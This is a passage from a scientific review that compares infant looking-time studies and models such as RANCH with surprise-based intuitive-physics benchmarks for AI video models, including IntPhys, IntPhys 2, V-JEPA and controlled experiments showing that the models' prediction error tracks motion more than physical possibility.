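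The direction of infants' preference seems to vary with the task. In a meta-analysis of studies in which infants picked out words in their native language, Bergmann and Cristia found a preference for familiar words throughout the first year. When infants learned new words from statistical patterns in speech, a separate meta-analysis found a preference for novelty from 4 to 11 months. Exposure and age alone can't easily explain this difference.

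### Tests of the shift from familiar to novel

Raz and colleagues tested the predicted shift by varying how much each child saw before the test. In their first experiment, 64 children aged three to five watched animated monsters and pressed a key to move on. Most monsters in a block were the same, but one could be different. The children looked longer at the different monster even when they had seen the usual one only once, which is when a familiarity preference should be most likely.

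Children of this age might encode a monster in a single viewing, so the second experiment tested 66 infants aged 7 to 10 months. Each infant saw a cartoon animal between zero and nine times, for five seconds each time, and then saw either the same animal or a new one until they looked away. Every infant completed six of these blocks with different animals, so the researchers could compare short and long exposure within the same child. Infants lost interest in the familiar animal as exposure increased and came to prefer the new one, but no length of exposure made them prefer the familiar one. The team later added a third group, for a total of 103 infants, and found the same result.

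These results count against the idea that brief exposure generally makes infants prefer the familiar. They do not rule out a small preference, or one that appears only with harder displays or younger infants. The results may also depend on the choice of animals, because the team changed the display after pilot studies with the monsters failed to produce reliable habituation or preferences in infants. The results conflict with the second experiment by Bogartz and colleagues, in which infants looked longer at a familiar screen movement after three trials but not after seven. This might be because a swinging screen takes longer to encode than a walking cartoon animal, but that too is an explanation after the fact.

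ManyBabies 5 should provide a much larger test. Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023), in *ManyBabies 5*, planned to test at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months in about 40 laboratories. The displays are fractals and "fribbles", which are computer-generated figures with a body and up to four appendages. Each comes in a simple and a complex version, so the researchers fix complexity in advance. In the preferred procedure, an infant looks at one figure for a total of 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then sees it beside a new one for two periods of five seconds, with the sides swapped in between. The outcome is

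novelty preference = looking at the new figure ÷ looking at both figures

A value below 0.5 indicates a familiarity preference. The three main hypotheses are that this value rises with familiarization time, that it rises with age, and that it is higher for simple figures. All three could be true without any familiarity preference. For example, if the average rose from 0.52 after 5 seconds to 0.60 after 15, infants would have preferred novelty throughout. Confirming the shift that Hunter and Ames described also requires an average below 0.5 after short exposures.

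In the team's simulations, the design had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a familiarization-time effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but only a 63 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.3. The team planned to finish collecting data for *ManyBabies 5* in mid-2024, but the work has taken longer, and Lancaster University's project page gives August 2026 as the end date for its part. In June 2026 McMillan and colleagues still described the project as ongoing and presented results only for the first four ManyBabies projects.

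### Neither too predictable nor too surprising

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) quantified the vague notion of complexity. They showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a screen that repeatedly rose and fell in front of a toy. The toy was always there the first time. After that, it appeared with a fixed probability, which varied between sequences from 0 to 1. A sequence ended when the infant looked away for one second.

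The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner that counts what it has seen. With their choice of starting belief, the learner's forecast works out as

P(next event) = (times seen so far + 1) ÷ (all events so far + number of possible events)

Suppose the toy has appeared ten times out of ten. The learner gives another appearance a probability of 11/12, which is 0.13 bits of surprisal, and an empty space a probability of 1/12, which is 3.6 bits. Infants were more likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, roughly the surprisal of seeing the toy when it has appeared four of the last ten times.

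The curve was shallow. At one standard deviation from average surprisal, infants were about 5 per cent more likely to look away than at the average, and at two standard deviations about 23 per cent more likely (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop up from three boxes. When the learner's predictions also depended on the previous toy, the corresponding increases were 43 per cent and roughly fourfold (p = 0.00002). Neither analysis allowed for differences between infants, so both treated dozens of looks from one baby as independent, much as the 1985 analysis of the rotating screen did. The first result could easily lose significance in a stricter analysis, while the second, with its much smaller p-value, is less likely to.

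The finding fits poorly with a simple reading of violation-of-expectation (VoE) studies. If infants always looked longer at surprising events, they should keep watching when the toy unexpectedly vanishes. Kidd and colleagues also tested whether the toy's absence, or any change since the screen last rose, helped predict when infants looked away, and neither did in the first experiment. Even if eight-month-olds know that hidden objects persist, these infants may have stopped treating disappearances as strange, because they saw up to 42 sequences and toys vanished in most of them. They also had less time to study each outcome, since another event followed every two seconds, whereas in a VoE study the event usually ends and the infant can keep looking at the result.

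Kidd and colleagues suggest that the curve explains why infants sometimes prefer novel displays and sometimes familiar ones. If two displays are both fairly predictable, infants should prefer the more surprising one, which is usually the novel one. If both are very surprising, infants should prefer the more familiar one. A researcher therefore needs to know in advance where the displays fall on the curve, which is possible for counted events like these but much harder for a ball passing through a wall.

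Later evidence partly supports the curve. Kidd and colleagues reported a similar pattern with sequences of sounds in 2014. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* found that macaques moved their eyes fastest to events of intermediate surprisal. When surprisal was calculated from how often each event had occurred, this pattern remained after controlling for other variables (p = 0.011). When the calculation also included the preceding event, the controlled curve was mostly flat. In Kidd's second infant experiment, however, surprisal that took the preceding event into account was the better predictor. Yeung and colleagues found in their ball-drawing study that total looking neither rose steadily with surprise nor peaked in the middle.

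### Looking as a series of decisions

Unlike Kidd's learner, which calculates how surprising an event is, RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation) models the decision to look away. Cao, Raz, Saxe and Frank introduced it in 2022 and tested it on adults before extending it to infants. The model treats looking as a series of brief, imprecise glimpses, and after each one it compares the value of another glimpse with that of looking elsewhere.

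The version for infants works directly from pictures. ResNet-50, a neural network trained to classify images, converts each picture into a long list of numbers, which the researchers condense to three. RANCH then assumes that the pictures in a block are examples of one concept, such as a particular kind of animal, and that the concept has a typical value μ and a spread σ:

picture: y ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

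glimpse: z = y + noise

After each glimpse, it updates its beliefs about μ and σ by Bayes' rule:

P(μ, σ | glimpses) ∝ P(glimpses | μ, σ) × P(μ, σ)

It then calculates the expected information gain, or EIG, which is the average Bayesian surprise of the next glimpse over everything that glimpse might show:

EIG = Σ P(next glimpse = z) × KL(beliefs after z ‖ beliefs now)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Finally, the model compares this gain with a constant, W, that represents what the rest of the room has to offer:

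P(keep looking) = e^EIG ÷ (e^EIG + e^W)

The number of glimpses, suitably scaled, is the predicted looking time.

A simplified case shows why interest fades. Suppose the model has to learn only μ, and its initial uncertainty about μ equals the noise in one glimpse. The first glimpse then gives 0.5 bits of information, the second 0.29, the third 0.21 and the tenth 0.07. If looking elsewhere gives 0.2 bits, an observer who always takes the better option stops after three glimpses. RANCH's choices are partly random, so it would sometimes stop earlier or later. A new animal produces glimpses far from the current estimate of μ, which makes the model uncertain again about what the concept is like, so further glimpses become more informative. Noise is essential, because an observer with perfect sight would learn all it could about a picture at once and have no reason to keep looking.

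RANCH reproduced the main pattern in the 103 infants and in 470 adults who went through similar displays at their own pace. Versions of the model without noise or without learning fit the data poorly. The best-fitting version for infants had noisier perception than the best-fitting version for adults, which agrees with other evidence about infant vision.

The team then used the settings from that experiment to predict the results of a new one. After seeing an animal eight or nine times, 123 infants saw the same animal again or a display that differed in one respect. They looked about 40 per cent longer at a fruit or vegetable, or at two copies of the animal, than at the familiar display. They looked about 20 per cent longer at a different animal, though this was not quite significant, and turning the same animal to face the other way made little difference. RANCH explained 66 per cent of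 the variation, but it underestimated infants' interest in the pair, perhaps because infants respond to number itself, which the model does not represent.

This is a good result for a model of infant behaviour, but the fit apparently applies to averages across infants, not single looks. The typical error was 1.26 seconds, far less than the usual spread of individual looking times. The prediction also involved some adjustment, because the researchers had to shrink the picture values to suit the model's calculations, and to shrink them more for the second experiment. Without this step in the first experiment, the model produced longer looking times for familiar animals than for new ones.

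### Surprisal compared with learning

The team also replaced expected information gain with two other measures. The Bayesian surprise of the last glimpse fitted about as well. Surprisal fitted worse for both infants and adults, mainly because it mispredicted how long they looked at familiar pictures. This is probably because, as with television static, noise keeps every glimpse slightly unpredictable even when there is nothing left to learn. Information gain, by contrast, falls as a picture becomes familiar, as does infants' interest.

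This comparison is evidence against the idea that looking time directly measures surprisal, but it doesn't refute Kidd's curve. The surprisal version of RANCH always predicts a higher chance of continued looking when surprisal is higher, whereas Kidd's infants looked away from events that were too surprising. The team tested RANCH only against altered versions of itself, because earlier models don't predict looking time from pictures.

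Other models of learning make different predictions about familiarity. When there is only one concept to learn, RANCH always predicts that a new picture will teach more than a repeated one, so a reliable familiarity preference in ManyBabies 5 would be evidence against it. Raz and colleagues describe a rival model by Karni, Mattar, Emberson and Daw (2022) that also includes how often the infant will need the information. A baby might study a familiar face because it will keep appearing, even if a stranger's face would teach more. This model predicts both familiarity and novelty preferences. Dubey and Griffiths showed that attending to the familiar can be the best policy when past events are a good guide to future ones.

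Some evidence also suggests that infants learn when it is worth paying attention. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* describes an eye-tracking experiment with many sequences in which the early items were the most useful for predicting the rest. The researchers expected infants to look longer at the early items and disengage more readily from later ones, and concluded that infants learn to discount the less useful items. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives a reason for this selectivity. Infants who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random patterns, such as raindrops, from which they could learn nothing.

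For VoE studies, this means that looking time does not measure the size of a violation. A baby may detect a large mismatch and soon look away because it seems unlearnable, or watch a mild one for a long time because it seems worth working out. A difference in looking time between matched events can still show that infants distinguish them, and impossible events, besides being more surprising, probably often offer more to learn. The brain-scanning study of adults also leaves open whether longer looking reflects detecting a surprise or wanting to explain it.

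RANCH cannot yet be used to answer that question, because it learns about single pictures and does not model expectations about solid walls or hidden objects. An experiment could separate the two possibilities by showing infants an event that is equally improbable in two settings but helps predict what comes next in only one of them. If looking time reflects only the mismatch, infants should look equally long in both settings.

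## Paired-video tests of surprise in AI models

An infant's looking time depends on both what the infant noticed and when the infant chooses to look away. AI researchers avoid this complication by measuring a model's prediction error directly. Otherwise they have borrowed the infant design almost unchanged, comparing a model's surprise at a possible event and an impossible one in paired videos. One model gives the impossible event the higher surprise score in 98 per cent of pairs when the videos are simple and computer-generated, but it does little better than guessing on more realistic ones.

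### The first benchmarks

In 2018 Riochet and colleagues released IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos that tests whether models have learned that objects keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not appear or vanish. The videos come in groups of four. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this design with a silver ball rolling down a path. A brick obstacle blocks the path in two of the videos but not in the other two. In each pair, the ball changes course in one video and rolls straight on in the other. Changing course is possible only when the obstacle is there, and rolling straight on is possible only when it isn't.

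This arrangement rules out some of the rival explanations that complicated the infant studies. If a model always has a higher prediction error when the ball changes course, whether or not anything is in the way, it will be right about the clear path and wrong about the blocked one, so it will score 50 per cent. The rotating-screen experiments lacked this safeguard because the screen always swung further in the impossible event.

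Early successes came from models with some built-in knowledge of objects. ADEPT, which Smith and colleagues introduced in 2019, infers a rough set of objects from the image, then uses a physical simulation to predict what they will do. The researchers compared its surprise scores with human judgments of physical events. This is in principle a stricter test than counting correct pairs, since a model could rank every pair correctly and still give its highest scores to violations that people barely notice. PLATO, which Piloto and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns its physical expectations from video but relies on outlines that mark which pixels belong to which object. Piloto and colleagues also released Physical Concepts, a set of paired videos that researchers still use. General-purpose models that predicted pixels without help in finding objects scored close to chance on tests of this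 kind.

### Computing a surprise score

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model developed at Meta that has no built-in notion of an object. V-JEPA learns from ordinary video by filling in masked regions. An encoder turns the visible parts into features, which are lists of numbers describing small patches of the video, and a predictor estimates the features of the missing parts. Nobody trains the model to detect impossible events, and it does not change during the test.

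For a pair of IntPhys videos, the computation runs as follows:

1. The researchers keep every second frame of a video and take a window of 16 of those frames, about two seconds. The first few frames, say four, are the context, and the other 12 are the part to predict.
2. The encoder turns the four context frames into features, and the predictor uses these to forecast the features of the next 12 frames.
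3. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, processes the whole window. Its features for the last 12 frames represent what actually occurred.
4. The distance between the forecast and the actual features is the surprise score for that window.
5. The window moves forward by two frames, and the researchers repeat the calculation until the end of the video. They then average the scores.
6. They do the same for the matched video and compare the two averages.

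In symbols, with the window starting at frame t:

Sₜ = average of |predicted feature − actual feature|

clip score = average of Sₜ over all windows

A pair counts as correct if the impossible video has the higher clip score. The differences in score are small. For object permanence, the principle that hidden objects continue to exist, the average was about 0.568 for impossible videos and 0.560 for possible ones.

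A model that predicts features instead of pixels does not have to predict every flickering leaf, because the encoder can discard details that are hard to predict. But if the encoder discards a detail that matters, such as an object's colour, a change in that detail will not raise the surprise score.

The length of the context also affects the results. With a shorter context, the model has less information and must forecast further ahead. Garrido and colleagues tried five lengths and, for most tests, reported the best result for each physical principle. They defend this as a way to find out whether the model has the necessary information at all, but reporting the best results makes the scores an upper estimate of how well the model would do with settings fixed in advance.

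On IntPhys they instead took the lowest score across all context lengths for each starting frame, partly to remove spikes caused by ordinary events. For example, an object entering the scene from outside the frame is hard to predict, so the score jumps even though nothing impossible has happened.

### What V-JEPA detects

V-JEPA ranked 98 per cent of IntPhys pairs correctly. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, another set of simulated videos that covers more physical principles, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 untrained networks with random settings. If these score above 50 per cent, the videos must contain some visible difference that a model can detect without having learned any physics. V-JEPA was the only model that clearly beat the untrained networks on all three sets. VideoMAEv2, a similar model that predicts pixels, did only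 slightly better than the untrained networks.

A smaller version of V-JEPA shows where the untrained baseline matters:

| Principle and test | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence, IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Object permanence, InfLevel-lab | 72% | 53% |
| Support, GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity, GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia, GRASP | 62% | 54% |

The untrained networks score near 50 per cent on IntPhys, where the groups of four videos cancel most irrelevant differences. They score higher on GRASP, which was designed for judging one video at a time and has less carefully matched pairs. The 62 per cent for inertia is therefore only 8 points above the untrained score, although it is 12 points above chance.

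V-JEPA showed no significant gain over the untrained networks on solidity or collisions. It also showed none on gravity in InfLevel-lab, but that result is uninformative because the gravity and solidity tests in that set depend on an earlier video that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA cannot keep that video in memory. As in infant studies, a null result may come from limited memory rather than a missing expectation.

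A version of the model trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still ranked more than 70 per cent of pairs correctly for every IntPhys principle. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without innate knowledge of objects. The result is good evidence that a general learning method can produce sensitivity to some violations of intuitive physics, but it does not show that infants learn the same way. "Understanding" is also a strong word for a difference in average error between two matched clips.

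A later result also casts doubt on the GRASP score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a test on 2,048 GRASP pairs that always used two context frames and 14 predicted frames, rather than the best context length for each principle. The original V-JEPA scored 50.7 per cent, a version with further training on video scored 55.6, and Time-JEPA itself, which also learns from physical measurements over time, scored 57.8. The V-JEPA model may not be the version that scored 66 per cent, so the choice of context may not explain the whole gap. Garrido and colleagues had found that fixing the context length lowered V-JEPA's score relatively little.

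### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, which left little room to measure further progress. Bordes and colleagues therefore built IntPhys 2, which has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, detailed backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. Like IntPhys, it arranges its videos in groups of four, and it adds solidity to the principles tested. The critical object always goes out of view for a time, often because the camera turns away or passes behind a wall.

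The table compares scores on the two benchmarks. The main set of IntPhys 2 has 506 pairs, and the held-out set, whose answers are secret, has 172.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Even the low scores on the main set are somewhat inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. If a model guessed on 506 pairs in each of 12 independent runs, its best run would score about 53.6 per cent on average. The actual runs were not independent, so picking the best one raises the score by less than this, but 53.8 per cent is still hard to tell from guessing. V-JEPA 2's 57.5 per cent is probably better than guessing.

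The held-out set gives a cleaner estimate because each model was run on it only once. V-JEPA 2 got 97 of the 172 pairs right. Random guessing would get 86 right on average, and at least 97 right about one time in 18.

People judged 96.4 per cent of the main videos and 92.4 per cent of the held-out ones correctly. Their task was harder than that of the models in the table, since they rated the plausibility of each video separately instead of choosing between two. However, they first watched ten possible videos, and each person rated all four videos in a group, so they could compare them from memory. The published scores are also majority votes among three people. These advantages don't come close to explaining the gap of about 36 points on the held-out set.

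Human accuracy was easier to match on the original IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA matched or beat online workers on every principle, even when it scored each video separately. But according to Bordes and colleagues, the artificial walls that hid objects in IntPhys had lowered human performance. More natural ways of hiding objects seem to have helped people, while the new scenes made the task much harder for the models.

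Limited memory is one likely reason for the near-chance results on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA processes at most three or four seconds of video, and many objects in IntPhys 2 stay out of sight for longer than in the older tests. If an object is hidden before a window begins, it does not appear in the context, so its failure to reappear cannot raise the prediction error. The researchers lowered the frame rate to cover more time, but this makes motion jerkier and harder to predict. The moving camera is a less convincing explanation, because the models were also near chance when the camera stayed still.

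IntPhys 2 remains far from solved in later results. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reported surprise-based scores between 50 and 54 per cent for four models. One of them, a V-JEPA 2 model, scored 52 per cent, more than 5 points below the figure Bordes and colleagues had reported for a model of the same type. When differences are this small, the choice of settings can affect scores as much as the choice of model.

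Other researchers have trained classifiers on the models' internal features, using videos labelled as possible or impossible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55 to 68 per cent for single videos, depending on the model and the principle. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, obtained 57.9 per cent with a V-JEPA 2 model. Because the classifiers learn from examples of violations, their accuracies do not measure surprise. The results suggest that some models contain slightly more information about impossible events than their prediction errors show, though still not much.

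Bordes and colleagues also tested several chatbots that accept video by asking them whether each video was possible. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 56 per cent. Those models are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to current ones. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts new entries and keeps the held-out answers private so that models can't train on them.

### Teleported objects and changes of colour

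The V-JEPA models only watch video, but in *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a world model for controlling an agent, which also takes the agent's actions into account. The model is very small by current standards, with 15 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They trained it separately on simulated tasks, including moving between two rooms, pushing a block and handling a cube with a robot arm. At each step, the model predicts the features of the next image, and its surprise score is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

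Maes and colleagues compared an ordinary sequence with two altered versions. In one, an object abruptly changed colour, and in the other, one or more objects jumped to a random place. The jump raised the score sharply in all three environments (p < 0.01 in each), while the colour change caused a smaller, non-significant rise. They conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical disturbances than to visual ones.

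This comparison is useful because it separates one kind of visible change from another, as infant researchers try to separate surprise from perceptual novelty. But a significant result for jumps and a non-significant one for colours do not establish that the two differ, which was also a problem in the eye-tracking study of infants watching ball draws. The changes were also not equally large. Moving a block across the screen may alter the features more than repainting it would, even in a model that had learned nothing about how objects move.

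It is also debatable whether an abrupt colour change is merely visual. Real blocks do not suddenly turn from red to blue, and IntPhys 2 counts it as a violation if an object's appearance changes while the object is hidden. A low score for the colour change could therefore mean that the model ignores irrelevant details, or that it lacks an expectation most people have. Missing a colour change would be a serious fault in a robot that sorts fruit by ripeness.

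### Infants and machines on the same material

In most of this research, infants and models see different events, so a difference in results may come from the events themselves. In 2023 Stojnić and colleagues removed that problem by showing 11-month-olds and neural networks the same kind of animations, in which simple shapes moved as if they had goals. The infants expected a shape to take an efficient route and to pursue a particular object, even if that object was in a new place. The networks did not reproduce these expectations.

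Infant and model scores are not on the same scale, even when the videos are identical. Hunger and distraction add noise to infants' looking times but not to a model's prediction errors, so a similar score doesn't mean that a model has about as much knowledge as a baby. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5 per cent on the main set of IntPhys 2, close to the 58 per cent for single looks in the pooled infant studies. If it had a strong expectation that hidden objects persist, and its window contained the relevant frames, it should have scored much higher.

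Another approach is to train a model on video similar to what an infant sees. Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. If the kind of video matters more than the amount, this model might do better than models trained on internet video. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54 per cent, a VideoMAE model trained on SAYCam scored 53 per cent, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52 per cent.

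Su and colleagues suggest that current models may need more than visual data to learn intuitive physics, and that infants may also need to connect what they see with their own movements. This is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support. Every model was close to chance, including the one with thousands of times more video, so the test was too hard to show whether children's video is better or worse than other video. The tutorial-trained model also scored near chance, although a model trained on the same amount of tutorial footage had done well on the original IntPhys. A score near chance on IntPhys 2 therefore does not mean that a model has learned nothing about objects.

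The 472 hours of video is also a small amount by a child's standards, since a baby who is awake for ten hours a day sees that much in less than seven weeks. And a camera records only roughly where a child is facing, not what the child chooses to look at or touch.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, used easier material. They trained another V-JEPA model on BabyView, a larger collection of children's head-camera video, and compared it with the SAYCam model and two models trained on large general video collections. On the continuity videos from Physical Concepts, the SAYCam model, trained on a few hundred hours of children's video, ranked about 80 per cent of pairs correctly. The original V-JEPA, trained on two million general videos, ranked about 68 per cent correctly. The SAYCam model's advantage disappeared when Xu and Cai checked where in the image the prediction error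 was higher.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

An ordinary paired score averages the error over the whole image and the whole video. Xu and Cai marked the frames and patches where each violation was visible and compared the two videos only there. If a ball vanishes, the model's error should be higher where the ball would have been. By this local measure, the SAYCam model's accuracy on continuity fell from about 80 to 54 per cent, while the original V-JEPA's rose from about 68 to 73. Much of the SAYCam model's apparent success therefore came from error elsewhere in the image.

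Xu and Cai also examined an early version of their BabyView model on 150 pairs:

| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct over the whole video** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole video** | 24 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7 per cent). Of the 66 pairs that this model got right by the usual measure, 19 had a lower error at the violation itself. This version of the model was no better than chance overall, so many of its correct answers were presumably due to luck. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs.

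Error outside the marked region can be relevant, since a missing ball might also affect the features of patches around it, but it makes a paired score harder to interpret. Matching the videos ensures that the impossible event, or something that follows from it, caused the difference in error, but not that the error rose because a physical expectation was broken. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models had a higher error at the critical place in the possible video. Xu and Cai suspect this was because an object was moving there in the possible video and absent in the impossible one, and movement is harder to predict than an empty background.

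Su and colleagues found a related problem on IntPhys 2. They plotted frame-by-frame surprise scores for two pairs of videos, one that all their V-JEPA models had ranked correctly and one that all had ranked wrongly. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. When two videos' average scores are that close, slight visual noise can determine which is higher, but the paired test still counts the model's ranking as either right or wrong.

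### Without the matched video

A high paired score shows that a model responds differently to a violation when researchers hold everything else constant. The comparison is a sensible first test, because a model that fails it is unlikely to be useful as an alarm. However, a deployed system never has a matched video to compare with the one it is watching.

The V-JEPA results show how much the matched video helps. Garrido and colleagues also compared possible and impossible IntPhys videos without pairing them. If the scores follow bell curves, their published figures imply that a randomly chosen impossible video has a higher average score than a randomly chosen possible one only about 65 per cent of the time. The violation added about 0.008 to the score on average, but the scores of possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.016, and pairing removes that variation.

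For single videos, using the highest window score instead of the average gave better results, because a brief violation no longer gets lost among ordinary windows. By the same calculation, this raises the figure to about 71 per cent for continuity and 85 per cent for the other two principles. The average still worked better for pairs, so the best score for a benchmark may not be the best one for an alarm.

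A model can score 85 per cent on paired videos and still be a poor alarm on single ones. For object permanence, the highest surprise scores of possible videos varied much more than those of impossible ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a threshold that gave false alarms on 5 per cent of possible videos would catch only about one violation in nine. This estimate is rough because it depends on the few highest-scoring possible videos, but those are the ones that cause false alarms, and a paired test doesn't measure how common they are. All these videos also came from one simulator, whereas the scenes in front of a working camera vary far more. On IntPhys 2, which has more varied scenes, Bordes and colleagues found that V-JEPA and its rivals were close to chance on single videos. When Hristov and colleagues set a threshold in advance and applied it to new scenes, it flagged many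 possible events as impossible.

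## Controlled experiments on what a model's surprise responds to

If a model's prediction error is high for many physically possible events, the error may depend on something other than physics, such as an object's movement or colour. A researcher can test for an effect of movement by showing the same movement in one setting where it is possible and in another where it is not. Hristov and colleagues did this with V-JEPA 2 and found that the error depended on the movement rather than on whether it was possible.

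### A sphere that stops or falls

In the simulations, a sphere dropped toward a small platform that was either solid or had a gap in the middle. In each setting, the sphere stopped either at the platform's height or lower down. Stopping at the platform's height was possible only if the platform was solid, and falling past it was possible only if there was a gap.

The researchers made 256 versions of the scene, varying the sphere's size, colour and position, the time it reached the platform, and the camera angle. Each version had all four combinations of platform and movement, and each combination came in three colour schemes: the original colours, colours shifted throughout the clip, and colours that shifted partway through. This gave 256 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 clips.

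Each clip lasted four seconds. The model received the first second, which ended shortly before the sphere reached the platform, and forecast the features of the remaining three. For a given platform and appearance, the clips with the two endings had the same first second, so the model made the same forecast for both, and any difference in error came from the ending alone.

With the original colours, the average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The error for the impossible ending was 0.0069 higher than for the possible one over the gap, but 0.0067 lower on the solid platform, and both differences were statistically clear. If the error tracked physical possibility, it would have been higher for the impossible ending in both settings.

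These two numbers are enough to estimate separate effects of movement and impossibility. Let M be the extra error for stopping instead of falling, and P the extra error for an impossible ending instead of a possible one:

gap: impossible − possible = P + M = 0.0069

solid platform: impossible − possible = P − M = −0.0067

Solving these gives about 0.0068 for M and about 0.0001 for P, so movement had a far larger effect than impossibility. Given the published margins of error, P could be somewhat larger, but it is probably still less than a tenth of M. With the colours shifted throughout, P was slightly below zero.

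The calculation assumes that movement affects the error equally in both settings. The settings also differed in their shadows and in how much of the sphere the platform hid, which could have masked some effect of impossibility.

The experiment does not show why stopping raised the error. Perhaps the model, given a second of falling, predicts more falling, whatever is underneath. It would then have a high error for a ball that hangs in midair but a low one for a ball that drops through a shelf. That would fit earlier results from Garrido and colleagues, whose V-JEPA model did very well on support but no better than untrained networks on solidity.

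### One threshold for both platforms

Hristov and colleagues used a threshold on the error to decide when to raise an alarm. They chose the threshold that worked best on 24 separate versions of the scene and applied it unchanged to the 256 test versions. The table shows the share of clips in the original colours that raised an alarm.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | 100% (possible) | 54% (impossible) |
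| **Gap** | 99% (impossible) | 38% (possible) |

Balanced accuracy was 80.7 per cent over the gap and 27.1 per cent on the solid platform, an average of 53.9 per cent. The alarm went off for about 69 per cent of possible clips and 77 per cent of impossible ones. If half the clips were impossible, only about 53 per cent of alarms would be for impossible clips, so an operator would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

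Falls raised more alarms with the solid platform than with the gap, but this is not clear evidence of sensitivity to solidity. The difference in error between stopping and falling was almost the same in both settings, so the solid platform must have shifted the error by about the same amount for possible stops as for impossible falls.

A different threshold would probably not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve was 0.88 over the gap, 0.08 on the solid platform and 0.50 for both together. An area of 0.08 means that the error separated possible from impossible clips quite well, but was usually higher for the possible ones. Flagging low error instead of high error would therefore make detection work on the solid platform but fail over the gap. Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 was a fairly good detector of impossible events.

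Prediction error does not always follow movement, however. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did well on IntPhys, where a score that followed only movement would get 50 per cent. But IntPhys does not test whether platforms hold objects up. The sphere experiment used one model and one kind of simulated scene, so it is strong evidence of a failure with platforms but weaker evidence about surprise scores in general.

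### Still frames, changed colours and wrong actions

Hristov and colleagues also looked for other influences on the error. They took 192 videos from Physion++, a collection of simulated physical interactions such as collisions and falling dominoes, and cut them into windows of 16 frames. They made still versions of the windows by repeating a single frame 16 times. A person would find these easy to predict, but a smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error on the still versions than on the originals. In a typical video, about 84 per cent of the original windows had an error no higher than the average for their still versions.

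Some of this could be a reasonable response, because it is odd for a domino to freeze halfway through its fall. That explanation does not work for scenes where almost nothing was moving before the freeze. In an earlier test of ten videos, six contained high-scoring windows with almost no visible motion, and freezing those windows raised their scores further. The original high scores can hardly have come from a physical violation, because almost nothing was happening. However, the researchers had picked these windows as examples, so the windows do not show how common the problem is.

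Shifting the hue throughout a 16-frame window had the opposite effect, lowering the average error, and so did darkening every frame. Changing only the last four frames had no clear effect on average. In these Physion++ tests, the encoder processed the whole window before the researchers selected the context features, so information about the later frames could reach the predictor. The results might therefore differ for a model that receives only the earlier frames, as in the sphere experiment.

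Tests of models that take an agent's actions into account were more encouraging. The researchers used LeWorldModel and two models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, that make predictions from the features of a pre-trained image network. They kept the resulting image fixed and gave each model either the action that had produced it or the reverse action. The reverse action raised the average error in all three models. This is good evidence that the error partly reflects an expectation about the action, because only the forecast changed.

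However, colour changes also raised these models' errors, even though every object stayed in the same place. In the block-pushing task, the researchers compared a wrong action with a colour change that altered the image by about the same amount. The colour change raised DINO-WM's error about 16 times as much as the wrong action did, and JEPA-WM's about six times as much. These ratios do not show that the models are more sensitive to colour than to actions, because equal changes in pixels may not be equally predictable. But a high error alone is not enough to tell whether the action was wrong or the colour had changed.

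LeWorldModel's error also depended on which colour the block turned. In 233 of 256 episodes, the error was higher for blue than for a shade of orange that changed the image by the same amount. The forecast was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the encoder represents the two colours. Blue is the agent's colour in this task, so a block turning blue may be relevant to the model.

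### Information in the features and in the error

A model's features can contain information about physics that its prediction error does not show. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's features, and it was right about 58 per cent of the time on IntPhys 2. Classifiers using VideoMAE2's features or simple pixel statistics stayed near 50 per cent. Another classifier was right about 98 per cent of the time when identifying which of four colour treatments a video had received.

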